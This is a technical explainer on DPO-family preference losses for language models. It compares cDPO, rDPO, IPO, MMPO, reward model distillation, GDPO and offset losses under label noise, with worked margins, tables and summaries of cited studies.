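The rDPO loss is the cDPO loss with a smoothing rate of −ε/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO rewards the margin that cDPO penalizes. Flipping labels at random with probability ρ has the same effect on the average label as smoothing at rate ρ, and the negative rate reverses that effect when ε = ρ.

Correcting for flipped labels requires a negative smoothing rate, which gives a target above 1. For a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the smoothing rate is −0.33, the response labelled as preferred has a target of 1.33, and the other has a target of −0.33. No probability can reach 1.33, so the gradient weight, which is DPO's plus ε/(1 − 2ε), never falls below 0.33. This minimum is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4.

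On a pair with one label, the rDPO loss therefore has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.69 at a margin of 0, −0.95 at 3 and −2.0 at 6, and it falls by about a third for every further unit. It still rewards a higher margin at the point where cDPO would start pulling the margin back. In the simplified policy from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, DPO needs about 22,000 units of training time to reach a margin of 10. By the same calculation, rDPO at ε = 0.2 needs about 26, because its gradient weight stays above a third and the margin grows in proportion to time. The exact likelihood has no finite target on a single label either, but its loss stays between 0.22 and 1.61 at this ε, and its gradient fades as the margin grows.

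Repeated labels can supply the missing bound, since opposite labels on a pair push its margin in opposite directions. With ε = 0.2, rDPO has a finite best margin only if the share of labels for the first response is strictly between 20% and 80%. The long-run share in the running example, 74%, is inside that range. But if only five annotators label the pair, they will split 4–1 or 5–0 in either direction 63% of the time, and then no finite margin is best. Labels on similar pairs can have the same effect as repeated labels if the network treats the pairs alike.

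### Two formulas under one name

The formula for cDPO sometimes appears in print as rDPO. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for rDPO, but the loss they print is (1 − ε) times the DPO loss plus ε times the loss on the reversed pair, which is cDPO. They describe this loss as a form of label smoothing and prove that their own method, which adjusts a target margin for each pair, approximates cDPO with a smoothing rate that varies by pair. Their benchmark results also include a row labelled rDPO, and anyone using that row needs to check which loss the code computed.

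The rDPO formula differs from cDPO's in its minus sign and its divisor, 1 − 2ε. The usual sanity check, setting ε = 0, doesn't distinguish them because both then reduce to DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rDPO formula with both features and notes that the divisor reaches zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. A negative training loss also points to rDPO, because cDPO's loss can't fall below its positive floor.

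### Negative smoothing in image classification

Research on image classifiers had reached the same idea earlier. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, asked which smoothing rate works best when training labels are wrong, and allowed the rate to be negative. Their rate follows the image-classification convention, so with two classes it is twice ε. In DPO's terms, their main theorem for two classes with random flips states that if ε* is the best smoothing rate on clean labels, the best rate at flip rate ρ is

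(ε* − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

When ε* = 0, this is rDPO's negative smoothing rate. Wei and colleagues also prove that when labels are flipped at random, two older corrections for noisy labels are forms of negative smoothing. One reweights the losses, as rDPO does, and the other adjusts the model's predictions for the flips, as the exact likelihood does.

The formula implies that noisier data needs less smoothing, because flipped labels already smooth the data. Setting ε to the flip rate instead increases smoothing as more labels are flipped. If smoothing at 0.1 is best on clean labels, the best rate falls to 0.056 when 5% of labels are flipped, to zero at 10%, and to −0.17 at 20%.

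Their experiments support this much more strongly at high noise levels than at low ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced labels at random and compared smoothing rates from −6 to 0.8 on their scale. With 20% of labels wrong, test accuracy was 85.1% without smoothing and 88.9% with either the best positive or the best negative rate. With 60% wrong, it was 75.3% without smoothing, 74.2% with the best positive rate and 77.4% with the best negative rate. When 20% of labels were wrong and the errors favoured particular classes, positive smoothing did better than negative smoothing, with 90.5% against 89.7%.

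The theory doesn't fully explain these results. For ten classes, if no smoothing is best on clean labels, the theory predicts a best rate of about −0.3 at 20% noise and −2 at 60%. But the most extreme rate Wei and colleagues tried, −6, gave the highest accuracy at each noise level. They also found that training with negative smoothing often got stuck in poor solutions, so they tried starting from a network trained with the ordinary loss as well, and reported whichever run was better.

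They also measured the loss on a small two-class dataset. On clean labels it was 0.18. On noisy labels, negative smoothing at the rate that matched the flips gave a loss between 0.19 and 0.22, close to the clean value, as the theory predicts. But the smoothed loss has no lower bound, so it can keep falling when the rate is too high. The training loss fell to about −62,000 when they applied the correction for 30% flips to data with 10% flips, and to −37 when they applied the correction for 10% flips to clean labels.

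### rDPO's guarantee and its price

The main theorem in *Provably Robust DPO* bounds how far the reward of an rDPO policy falls short of the best policy's. If the policy has d parameters and the data has n pairs, the shortfall is at most of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n).

At ε = 0, this is a bound for DPO on clean labels, so label noise multiplies the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). To reach the same bound as DPO on clean labels, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

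The correction relies on two strong assumptions, that every label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the pair, and that the user knows that chance. In their experiments, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues either inserted the flips themselves or tried several values of ε and kept the best. If a judge favors long answers, the first assumption fails, and subtracting a uniform share of reversed labels corrects some pairs too much and others too little.

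The theorem also covers only log-linear policies, and it requires the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction that matters for the reward. For neural networks, the error bound does not shrink to zero as the data grows. The proof rules out unbounded margins by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded. This assumption introduces a constant that grows exponentially with the largest margin the policy can reach, and the constant is about 400 when that margin is 6.

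rDPO's correction makes the loss right on average, but it also makes the loss more sensitive to each label. Flipping one label changes the gradient under rDPO by 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much as under DPO, while cDPO multiplies the change by 1 − 2ε. The spread in the loss scales the same way. For a pair with a margin of 3 and a 20% chance of a flip, the standard deviation of the loss is 2.0 under rDPO, 1.2 under DPO and 0.72 under cDPO. This spread averages out with unlimited labels, so only rDPO's lack of bias matters, but with one label per pair, a biased loss with less spread can do better.

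### cDPO as a regularizer

This trade-off is the best argument for cDPO. A regularizer, a term that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, can help without describing the errors in the data. If we treat cDPO as a regularizer, ε sets the confidence at which training on a pair should stop, and it need not equal the flip rate.

*An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (Shoham, Avidor and Israel, 2021) shows that losses with a regularizer such as label smoothing become symmetric as the regularizer's weight goes to infinity. A loss is symmetric if its values over all possible labels sum to the same constant, whatever the model predicts. With two classes and a symmetric loss, randomly flipping labels at a rate ρ below 1/2 multiplies the average loss by 1 − 2ρ and adds a constant, so the best model stays the same.

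In cDPO, the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the label has a relative weight of ε/(1 − 2ε), which goes to infinity as ε approaches one half. Strong smoothing therefore keeps the margin h close to zero, where the DPO loss is nearly the straight line 0.69 − h/2. This line is symmetric, with the losses for a label and its reversal always adding up to 1.39. Because its slope is constant, the labels that contradict the model most no longer get the extra weight that makes flipped pairs so influential in DPO. This makes the ranking of responses more robust to flipped labels, but the margins still shrink.

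Results from image classification are encouraging. Wei and colleagues compared ordinary positive smoothing with the correction that adjusts the model's predictions, which is the counterpart of the exact likelihood, in seven settings with artificial label noise. Smoothing was more accurate in five of them, though in one by only 0.04 percentage points. At 20% random noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 90.2%, against 84.9% for the correction and 86.5% for the ordinary loss. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) cites a 2020 study by Lukasik and colleagues as finding that smoothing has benefits comparable to loss correction. Chen and colleagues tested their theory of smoothing under several kinds of label noise, but left open whether smoothing helps when the labels are clean.

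All of this evidence measures classification accuracy, which depends on the order of the scores, and smoothing preserves that order. A DPO policy also depends on the gaps between scores, so these results only partly apply to DPO.

The two readings of ε also imply opposite adjustments for noisier data. Under the formula from Wei and colleagues, smoothing should decrease as the flip rate rises, because the wrong labels have already lowered the model's confidence. That holds if the network averages over similar pairs. If it memorizes individual labels, more flips mean more wrong answers learned with high confidence, and smoothing limits the harm from each one by keeping the target margin finite.

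## What margins do IPO and other soft-target losses aim for?

cDPO stops increasing a pair's margin at log((1 − ε)/ε), which depends only on the smoothing rate ε. Several other losses also stop at a finite margin, but they derive it from a bounded reward, ratings of the two responses, or a separate reward model's scores, not from flipped labels. Each target margin h still converts into a flip rate, ε = 1/(1 + exp(h)), at which cDPO would stop at the same margin. For example, a margin of 2.2 corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.1. The implied flip rate below is this converted value, which may be quite different from the actual share of wrong labels.

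### IPO and its fixed gap

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO). The paper's general objective is to maximize the average of an increasing function Ψ of the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one from the data, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Like β in RLHF, τ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same one that RLHF and DPO would reach. Log-odds go to infinity as the probability approaches 1, which is why DPO's margin has no limit. IPO instead uses the probability itself as the reward, which can't exceed 1.

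The best IPO policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(s(y)/τ), where s(y) is the average probability that annotators prefer y to a response from the data. The log-ratio gap between two responses is then the difference in their s values divided by τ. Azar and colleagues work through a case with two responses that are equally common in the data, where annotators always prefer the first. The first response wins against the second and ties with itself, so s is 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second, and the gap is 0.5/τ. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the first one a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1.

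To train on labelled pairs, IPO counts each pair twice. In the recorded order, the squared error is measured from a gap of 1/τ. In the swapped order, it is measured from a gap of zero. Adding the two errors and dropping a constant gives a single square centred halfway between them. With g for the log-ratio gap, the loss on a pair is

τ × (g − 1/(2τ))².

IPO has the same target gap for every pair, 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01. Azar and colleagues prove that the averaged loss has a unique minimum at the best IPO policy if the data covers the same responses as the reference policy.

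IPO's gradient weight is 1 − 2τg, which is 1 at the start of training, 0 at the target and −1 at twice the target. IPO therefore pulls back a pair above the target as strongly as it pushes up a pair the same distance below it. In cDPO, the pull on a pair above the target never exceeds ε.

IPO's weight on pairs where the model contradicts the label has no upper limit, whereas DPO's never exceeds 1. This difference has a limited effect because IPO keeps the gaps small. For example, if ten of 100 similar pairs have flipped labels, τ = 0.1, and the network treats the pairs alike, the gap settles at 4 nats instead of 5. Each correctly labeled pair then has a weight of 0.2 and each flipped pair a weight of 1.8, so the two groups balance.

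Using the same target margin for every pair can also make the targets inconsistent. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers responses that annotators have ranked in a chain. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, with a target gap of t for each pair. IPO can meet both targets exactly, which puts A 2t ahead of C. A third label, that A beats C, agrees with the other two and should increase confidence in A. But its target is also t, so IPO can't meet all three targets, and the best compromise puts A only 4t/3 ahead of C.

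The same thing happens with cDPO, though less strongly. At ε = 0.1, the extra label lowers A's margin over C from 4.4 to about 3.3. This is a drop of a quarter, compared with a third for IPO, because cDPO pulls large margins down more weakly.

### The flip rate that IPO implies

cDPO stops when β times the gap equals log((1 − ε)/ε). Setting the gap to IPO's 1/(2τ) and solving for ε gives

ε = 1/(1 + exp(β/(2τ))).

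If β = τ, so that cDPO and IPO give KL divergence the same weight, IPO's target margin is 0.5, the model's probability for the chosen response is 0.62, and the implied flip rate is 0.38. For cDPO to have the same target margin, a user would have to assume that 38% of the labels are wrong.

IPO's loss contains no β, so the conversion depends on the β of the cDPO run used for comparison. The table uses β = 0.1.

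| τ | Target gap (nats) | Target margin at β = 0.1 | Probability for the chosen response | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.023 | 22 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.488 |

The implied flip rate changes very quickly between τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. In their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues tried τ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for IPO, and smoothing rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for the cDPO formula, which they call rDPO. At β = 0.1, all three smoothing rates fall between the flip rates implied by τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. The IPO run at τ = 0.01 could therefore move about as far as cDPO with almost no smoothing, while the other three had to stop much earlier than any cDPO run. Differences in benchmark scores between the two losses may come mostly from where they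 stopped.

Published versions of the IPO formula also differ. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* writes IPO with the margin h in place of the gap and β in place of τ, so the target is h = 1/(2β). Since h is the gap multiplied by β, the target gap is 1/(2β²). At β = 0.1 that is 50 nats, ten times what the original formula gives at τ = 0.1. To interpret a value of τ or β for IPO, the reader therefore needs to know whether the code multiplies the gap by β.

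### Graded labels: a logarithm or a straight line

Both losses can use a soft label p̂ for each pair, an estimate of the share of annotators who would prefer the first response. The target margin for cDPO is the log-odds, log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). For IPO, suppose a share p̂ of the labels favours the first response and pulls the gap towards 1/(2τ), while the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ). A squared error is smallest at the average of its targets, so the target gap is

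(2p̂ − 1)/(2τ).

The IPO target is linear in p̂, while the cDPO target rises more and more steeply as p̂ approaches 1. The table shows both targets as margins, with two settings of τ.

| Soft label p̂ | cDPO target margin | IPO target margin, τ = β | IPO target margin, τ = β/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 2.0 |

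At τ = β, the IPO line is well below the cDPO curve for p̂ > 0.5. At τ = β/4, the line is tangent to the curve at p̂ = 0.5, and the two stay close up to about 0.75. At 0.95, cDPO's target is more than 1.5 times IPO's, and it grows without limit as p̂ approaches 1. With a suitable τ, the two losses therefore have almost the same targets for close calls, but cDPO has larger targets for clear preferences.

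Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds curve because it gives a small increase in a probability near 1 as much weight as a large increase near 50%. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 1.65 to the log-odds, as does going from 0.50 to 0.84. IPO gives the second change more than eight times as much weight as the first.

The best argument for the curve is that one policy can meet all its targets if the Bradley–Terry model is right. Under that model, if annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, they will prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. The log-odds are 2.2, 2.2 and 4.4, so cDPO with accurate soft labels can meet all three targets. The corresponding IPO targets are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98 of its maximum gap. No policy can meet all of these, since A's lead over C has to equal the sum of the other two, so minimizing the IPO loss gives a compromise. However, IPO doesn't assume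 the Bradley–Terry model, and real preferences can violate it, for instance when annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The choice between the curve and the line therefore depends partly on whether one believes that a single reward score per response explains the annotators' choices.

Errors in p̂ also matter, and IPO's linear target limits their effect. Soft labels from a vote are noisy when there are only a few annotators. If 80% of all annotators would prefer the first response, five randomly chosen annotators will all choose it 33% of the time. The soft label is then 1, and cDPO's target is infinite, as in DPO. IPO's target is 1/(2τ) instead of 0.6/(2τ), so its error is finite.

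*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* suggests replacing p̂ with (1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂) when annotators flip their labels at a known rate ε, which keeps every target finite. However, if the votes already contain the flips, the formula applies them a second time. With ε = 0.1, a 4–1 vote (p̂ = 0.8) gives 0.74, whereas undoing the flips, by the same algebra as rDPO, gives (0.8 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.875.

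Random label flips are easier to correct for in IPO than in DPO or cDPO. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, the observed share q satisfies 2q − 1 = (1 − 2ρ)(2p − 1), where p is the true preference, so flips multiply every IPO target margin by 1 − 2ρ regardless of p. With 20% of labels flipped, all target margins shrink to 60% of their clean values, and training with 0.6τ in place of τ restores them on average. Adjusting β can't do this for DPO or cDPO, because flips don't shrink all their margins by the same factor.

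By the same algebra, uniform label smoothing has the same effect in IPO as increasing τ. Setting p̂ = 1 − ε for every pair gives a target gap of (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), and dividing τ by 1 − 2ε without smoothing gives the same target.

### Targets from ratings

Many preference datasets rate each response, but developers normally keep only which response was rated higher. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference m between the two ratings to set the target. The loss is cDPO's, with the soft label p̂ = σ(γm) given by the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of σ(γm) are γm, so the target margin is γm, where the scaling parameter γ converts rating points into units of reward.

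In the paper's acrostic poem example, a response rated 10 has a soft label of 0.95 against one rated 1 and 0.7 against one rated 7. These labels correspond to margins of 2.9 and 0.85, or roughly 0.3 per rating point, and to implied flip rates of 5% and 30%. At β = 0.1, the target gaps are 29 and 8.5 nats.

Kim and colleagues also plot the soft label for γ up to 4.4. At that value, a one-point rating difference gives a soft label of 0.988, and a nine-point difference gives a target margin of about 40, or 400 nats at β = 0.1. An ordinary training run would not reach that margin, so the loss on such a pair is effectively DPO's. At γ = 0, every soft label is 0.5 and training leaves the policy at its reference. MMPO's target is finite for any γ, but it restrains the model only if γ is small enough.

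Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy. Accuracy depends on which response gets the higher reward, so it is only an indirect test of the size of the targets. They used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10, and SHP, a collection of answers to Reddit posts, for which they took positive votes minus negative votes as the rating. They report better benchmark scores and calibration than with DPO.

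Ratings distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, which a uniform ε can't do. But the label and the size of the difference usually come from the same rater, so they share errors. Suppose a rater prefers long answers and gives a long, bad response a 9 and a short, good one a 4. The label is wrong, and at γ = 0.3 MMPO trains towards a margin of 1.5 in the wrong direction. A wrong label does less damage when the rater gives the two responses similar scores, because the target margin is then near zero.

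### Targets from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. Their method, reward model distillation, first trains a reward model on the preference data in the usual way. The reward model then scores both responses in every pair once, before the policy's training begins. Finally, the policy trains on a squared error between its margin and the difference in scores:

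(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − h)².

The target margin is the reward difference r(y₁) − r(y₂), where y₁ is the response labelled as preferred, and the implied flip rate is 1/(1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂))). Unlike the earlier targets, this one can be negative, which happens when the reward model scores the rejected response higher. The loss then trains the policy against the recorded label, and the implied flip rate for that pair is above one half. cDPO and IPO with ordinary labels, and MMPO, always move the policy towards the preferred response until they reach the target.

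The loss doesn't use the labels, so it can also train on pairs that nobody has compared. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the true rewards are known and the pairs cover all possible responses, minimizing the loss gives the policy that RLHF aims for. They also show that IPO is a special case, with a reward of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The target margin is then 1, which is a gap of 1/β and equals IPO's gap when β = 2τ.

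A reward model can supply finite targets because it is a separate network, which a developer can regularize and stop early without affecting the policy. Without those measures, its margins should in principle also grow forever, since it trains on the same hard labels with the same logistic loss as DPO. Azar and colleagues had already suggested that reward models in RLHF are usually underfitted, and that this accidental underfitting protects the policy. Distillation provides the same protection deliberately. The quality of the targets depends on the reward model. If it memorizes flipped labels, the policy will inherit them, but if it averages over similar pairs, it will learn the right order with margins that the flips have shrunk.

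### The pessimistic version

To allow for a poor reward model, Fisch and colleagues replace the single model with a set of plausible ones. Their pessimistic objective maximizes the smallest improvement over the reference policy across the models in the set, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that, among the policies that match a reward model in the set, the solution is the one closest to the reference policy. The practical loss combines the distillation error for whichever reward model best fits the current policy in each batch with a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. This penalty rises when the trained policy gives too little probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy.

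The same penalty can be added to plain DPO. In a simplified analysis that holds the chosen response's probability fixed, this pessimistic DPO has a finite target gap of log(α − 1)/β, where α (greater than 2 for a positive target) sets the weight of the preference loss relative to the penalty. Multiplying by β gives a target margin of log(α − 1), which equals cDPO's when ε = 1/α, so α = 10 has the same target margin as 10% smoothing. Despite the matching target, Fisch and colleagues found that pessimistic DPO behaved differently from IPO on the chain of ranked responses, as its solution barely changed when they added the label that A beats C.

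### What distillation achieved

The main test of these methods used Reddit posts and their summaries. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model to act as an oracle and relabelled all the pairs with it, so that they could measure the true reward of any policy. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. In the full relabelled data, that share was 61%. The hardest sets were those where shorter summaries usually won, because the oracle tends to score longer ones higher.

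When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every method that used distillation earned significantly more reward than DPO and IPO. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, did best. During training, the ensemble member that best matched the policy often had the opposite bias to the training data, which may be why the ensemble helped. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single model did best. Pessimistic DPO, which uses no reward model, did no better than the distillation methods, so the benefit seems to come more from the reward model's targets than from the KL penalty.

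On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the gains were small. A Gemini judge preferred the ensemble method to the starting model on 65.8% of prompts, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Head to head, the ensemble method beat DPO on 49.7% of prompts and lost on 46.9%. Distillation from one reward model beat DPO on 48.2% of prompts and lost on the same share.

These results are good evidence that a separate reward model helps when the training pairs are a skewed sample. They are weaker evidence about wrong labels, since only the selection of pairs was biased and the oracle labelled every pair correctly by its own standard. The oracle and the distilled reward models also started from the same small language model, PaLM-2-XS, which could make the oracle's preferences easier for the distilled models to reproduce than real people's preferences. The experiments did not include cDPO.

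### Graded labels with no stopping point

Two other losses use graded information but, like DPO, have no finite target. Geometric DPO (GDPO), from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, replaces the probability of the chosen response with a weighted geometric average, π(y₁)^p̂ × π(y₂)^(1 − p̂), and swaps the two exponents for the rejected response. After simplification, the loss on a pair is

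−log σ((2p̂ − 1)h).

The gradient weight is (2p̂ − 1) × [1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)h)]. At h = 0 this equals cDPO's weight, p̂ − 0.5, so the two losses weight every pair identically at the start of training and differ only as the margins grow. The table gives their weights at a margin of 2.

| Soft label p̂ | cDPO weight at h = 2 | GDPO weight at h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.045 |
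| 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

When the vote on a pair is even, cDPO restores the reference policy's preference between the two responses, while GDPO ignores the pair. If an even vote is solid evidence that the responses are equally good, cDPO is right to use that evidence, which GDPO discards. If it mostly means that the rater couldn't tell which response was better, ignoring the pair is safer.

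GDPO's weight is never negative, so the margin on a pair with p̂ = 0.55 also grows without limit. As margins grow, the factor 2p̂ − 1 makes the weight fall more slowly for nearly even pairs than for clear ones. At a margin of 6, a pair with p̂ = 0.55 has a weight of 0.035, almost nine times that of a pair with p̂ = 0.95. GDPO therefore reduces the influence of unclear pairs early in training, when most margins are small, but on a long run these pairs have more influence than clear ones.

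GDPO also has no advantage over DPO unless the labels differ in confidence. With a uniform smoothing rate, p̂ is 1 − ε for every pair, and the loss is DPO's with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε.

The other loss moves the DPO curve sideways. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, propose the loss

−log σ(h − Δ),

where Δ is larger for clearer preferences. They derive it by adding random noise to the reward of each response. Without an offset, σ(h) is the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward is higher, and σ(h − Δ) is the probability that it is higher by at least Δ. The offset is α times an increasing function, usually the logarithm, of the difference between the two responses' scores. At α = 0, the loss is plain DPO.

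MMPO trains the margin toward a target value, while an offset sets a level that the margin should exceed. Suppose the scores for a pair correspond to a reward difference of 2. At a margin of 2, MMPO's weight is zero and training on the pair stops. With an offset of 2, the weight at the same margin is one half, as large as DPO's at the start of training, and it stays positive however large the margin grows.

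Because the offset depends on the logarithm of the score difference, it is negative for any difference below 1. In a test that steered film reviews towards positive sentiment, scores ranged from 0 to 2, so the largest possible offset at α = 1 was log 2, or 0.69. A difference of 0.05 gave an offset of −3, and the pair's weight at the start of training was 0.047 instead of 0.5. Much of the effect in that test must have come from giving near-ties less weight, as GDPO does, and much less from giving clear pairs more weight. With whole-number ratings, the smallest difference is 1, so offsets are never negative.

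Amini and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 in the same setting and found that larger offsets could bring higher reward but moved the model further from its starting point. Models trained with the logarithm of the score difference reached a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while those trained with the raw difference needed a divergence of about 1 to reach that score.

### Dynamic target margins are offsets

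Sun and colleagues propose a loss of the same form, −log σ(h − γᵢ), and call γᵢ a dynamic target margin. It is an offset in the sense above, because the weight at h = γᵢ is one half and training doesn't stop there. Their version needs no ratings because it sets γᵢ from the model's own margins. At each step, it divides a fixed total offset among recent pairs, giving more to pairs with larger margins. A penalty on uneven division keeps the offsets near their average.

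The earlier example can show how this affects flipped labels. It has 100 similar pairs, ten of them flipped, and a margin of 3 in favour of the better response. Suppose the correct pairs get an offset of 2 and the flipped ones get almost none.

| Offset | 90 correct pairs | 10 flipped pairs | Net push towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 4.3 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| 1.8 for every pair | 20.8 | −9.9 | 10.9 |
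| 2 for correct pairs, 0 for flipped | 24.2 | −9.5 | 14.7 |

The flipped pairs get almost the same weight in all three rows, since a pair that strongly contradicts the model already has a weight near 1. The offsets help by adding weight to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Most of the improvement comes from having an offset at all, and varying it by pair adds less. This fits the reported results with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, where the dynamic version of SimPO (a DPO variant that drops the reference policy and uses a fixed offset) had an average win rate about 1.5 percentage points above the fixed version. The dynamic method also reinforces the model's current preferences, so a mistaken preference that has already produced large margins gets larger offsets too.

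Sun and colleagues' theorem links the method to label smoothing with a rate, ε, that varies by pair. They solve for ε by setting the two loss values equal. For a pair with a positive margin, this gives ε the same sign as the change in the offset, so lowering the offset of an unclear pair produces a negative smoothing rate. That contradicts their description, in which unclear pairs get more smoothing. Training depends on gradients, though, and matching gradients gives ε the opposite sign, so the description is right and the formula is wrong. Lowering an offset weakens the push toward a larger margin, as smoothing does, and raising it strengthens that push. For example, a pair with a margin of 2 and an offset of 1 has the same gradient as cDPO with ε = −0.15. Positive offsets therefore correspond to rDPO's negative smoothing rate.

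### The targets side by side

In the table, m is the difference in ratings, Δr is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and all margins are in units of reward.

| Loss | Target margin | Implied flip rate | One rate for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0 | yes |
| cDPO | log((1 − ε)/ε) | ε | yes |
| IPO | β/(2τ) | 1/(1 + exp(β/(2τ))) | yes |
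| Pessimistic DPO | log(α − 1), in a simplified analysis | 1/α | yes |
| cDPO with soft labels | log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) | 1 − p̂ | no |
| IPO with soft labels | β(2p̂ − 1)/(2τ) | 1/(1 + exp(β(2p̂ − 1)/(2τ))) | no |
| MMPO | γm | 1/(1 + exp(γm)) | no |
| Reward model distillation | Δr | 1/(1 + exp(Δr)), above 0.5 if the reward model rejects the label | no |
| GDPO | none, unless p̂ = 0.5, when the pair has no effect | not defined | no |
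| DPO with an offset | none | not defined | no |
| Dynamic target margins | none | not defined | no |

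## How is the smoothing rate chosen, and what if it is wrong?

Both cDPO and rDPO need a value of ε that the preference pairs don't supply. Users can estimate it from how often annotators agree, compare several values on held-out data, or keep the library's default, which is usually 0. At 0, both losses become plain DPO.

### What annotator agreement implies

Suppose every pair has a definite better response, and two annotators each pick the wrong one at rate ρ, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

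A = (1 − ρ)² + ρ² = 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ).

Solving for ρ below one half gives ρ = [1 − √(2A − 1)]/2. An agreement rate A of 76% implies that 14% of labels are wrong, and a rate of 57% implies 31%.

These two rates come from an early version (April 2024) of the paper by Liang and colleagues. They compared human annotators, language-model judges and the dataset's own labels on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with competing summaries, and found agreement between 57% and 76%. They interpreted this as 25% to 45% noise, which is close to the disagreement rate of 24% to 43%. But the disagreement rate equals the labels' error rate only if the other rater never errs. For example, if the labels and a judge disagree on 24% of pairs and the judge is wrong on 10%, the labels are wrong on 17.5%.

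Both ranges are still too high, because they include honest disagreement. If 69% of annotators prefer one summary and 31% prefer the other, two of them will agree 57% of the time with no wrong labels at all. When a share p of annotators prefers the first response and flips also occur at rate ρ, the agreement rate satisfies

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ρ)² × (2p − 1)².

The agreement rate between two annotators can't separate flipped labels from differences of opinion. It determines only the product of (2p − 1) and (1 − 2ρ), where p is the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response and ρ is the flip rate. An agreement rate of 76% implies a flip rate of 14% if all annotators have the same preference, but 5% if p = 0.9. An agreement rate of 57% implies 31% if they all have the same preference, but 13% if p = 0.75. Large panels help a little because they can put an upper limit on ρ. If flips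 are equally likely on every pair, the share of labels for one response can't exceed 1 − ρ in the long run, so a pair on which 95% of a large panel agrees limits ρ to about 5%.

The disagreement rate can still be a sensible ε for cDPO. If a network memorizes the single label on each pair, every pair ends at the target confidence of 1 − ε. A new annotator would confirm that label with probability A, so the model's log loss on the new labels is lowest when ε = 1 − A, the disagreement rate. For such a network, 24% to 43% is the right range for ε, although it overstates the share of errors. A network that averages over similar pairs is already less confident because of the disagreement, so the same ε would be much too high.

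Experimenters who reverse labels on purpose tend to underestimate the share of wrong labels, because they know how many they reversed but not how many were already wrong. If 10% of labels were already wrong, reversing a random 20% leaves 26% wrong. On TL;DR, the loss that Liang and colleagues propose had a win rate 9 percentage points above DPO's before they reversed any labels, and they take this as a sign that the dataset contains many wrong labels. The evidence is indirect, since their loss may have other advantages.

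### Tuning on validation data

*Provably Robust DPO* proposes to tune the flip rate by cross-validation, which means training on one part of the data and scoring on another. This can lead to the wrong choice because the held-out labels usually contain the same flips. In the earlier example with a true preference of 0.9 and 20% flips, DPO learns 0.74 and rDPO with the right ε learns 0.9. On held-out labels with the same flips, the log loss is 0.57 for DPO and 0.68 for rDPO, so the comparison favours the model that has learned the noise. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues scored every method on a held-out fifth of the comparisons using clean labels, which developers seldom have for real data.

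Accuracy on held-out pairs is more robust to randomly flipped labels, because the flips change every model's measured accuracy in the same way and so don't affect the ranking. But ε mostly changes how strongly the model prefers a response, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the language-model tests by Luo and colleagues, average accuracy on clean test pairs after one pass over the data was 65.7% for both DPO and rDPO and 65.6% for cDPO. After two passes, DPO was slightly more accurate than rDPO, even though rDPO's responses won more comparisons.

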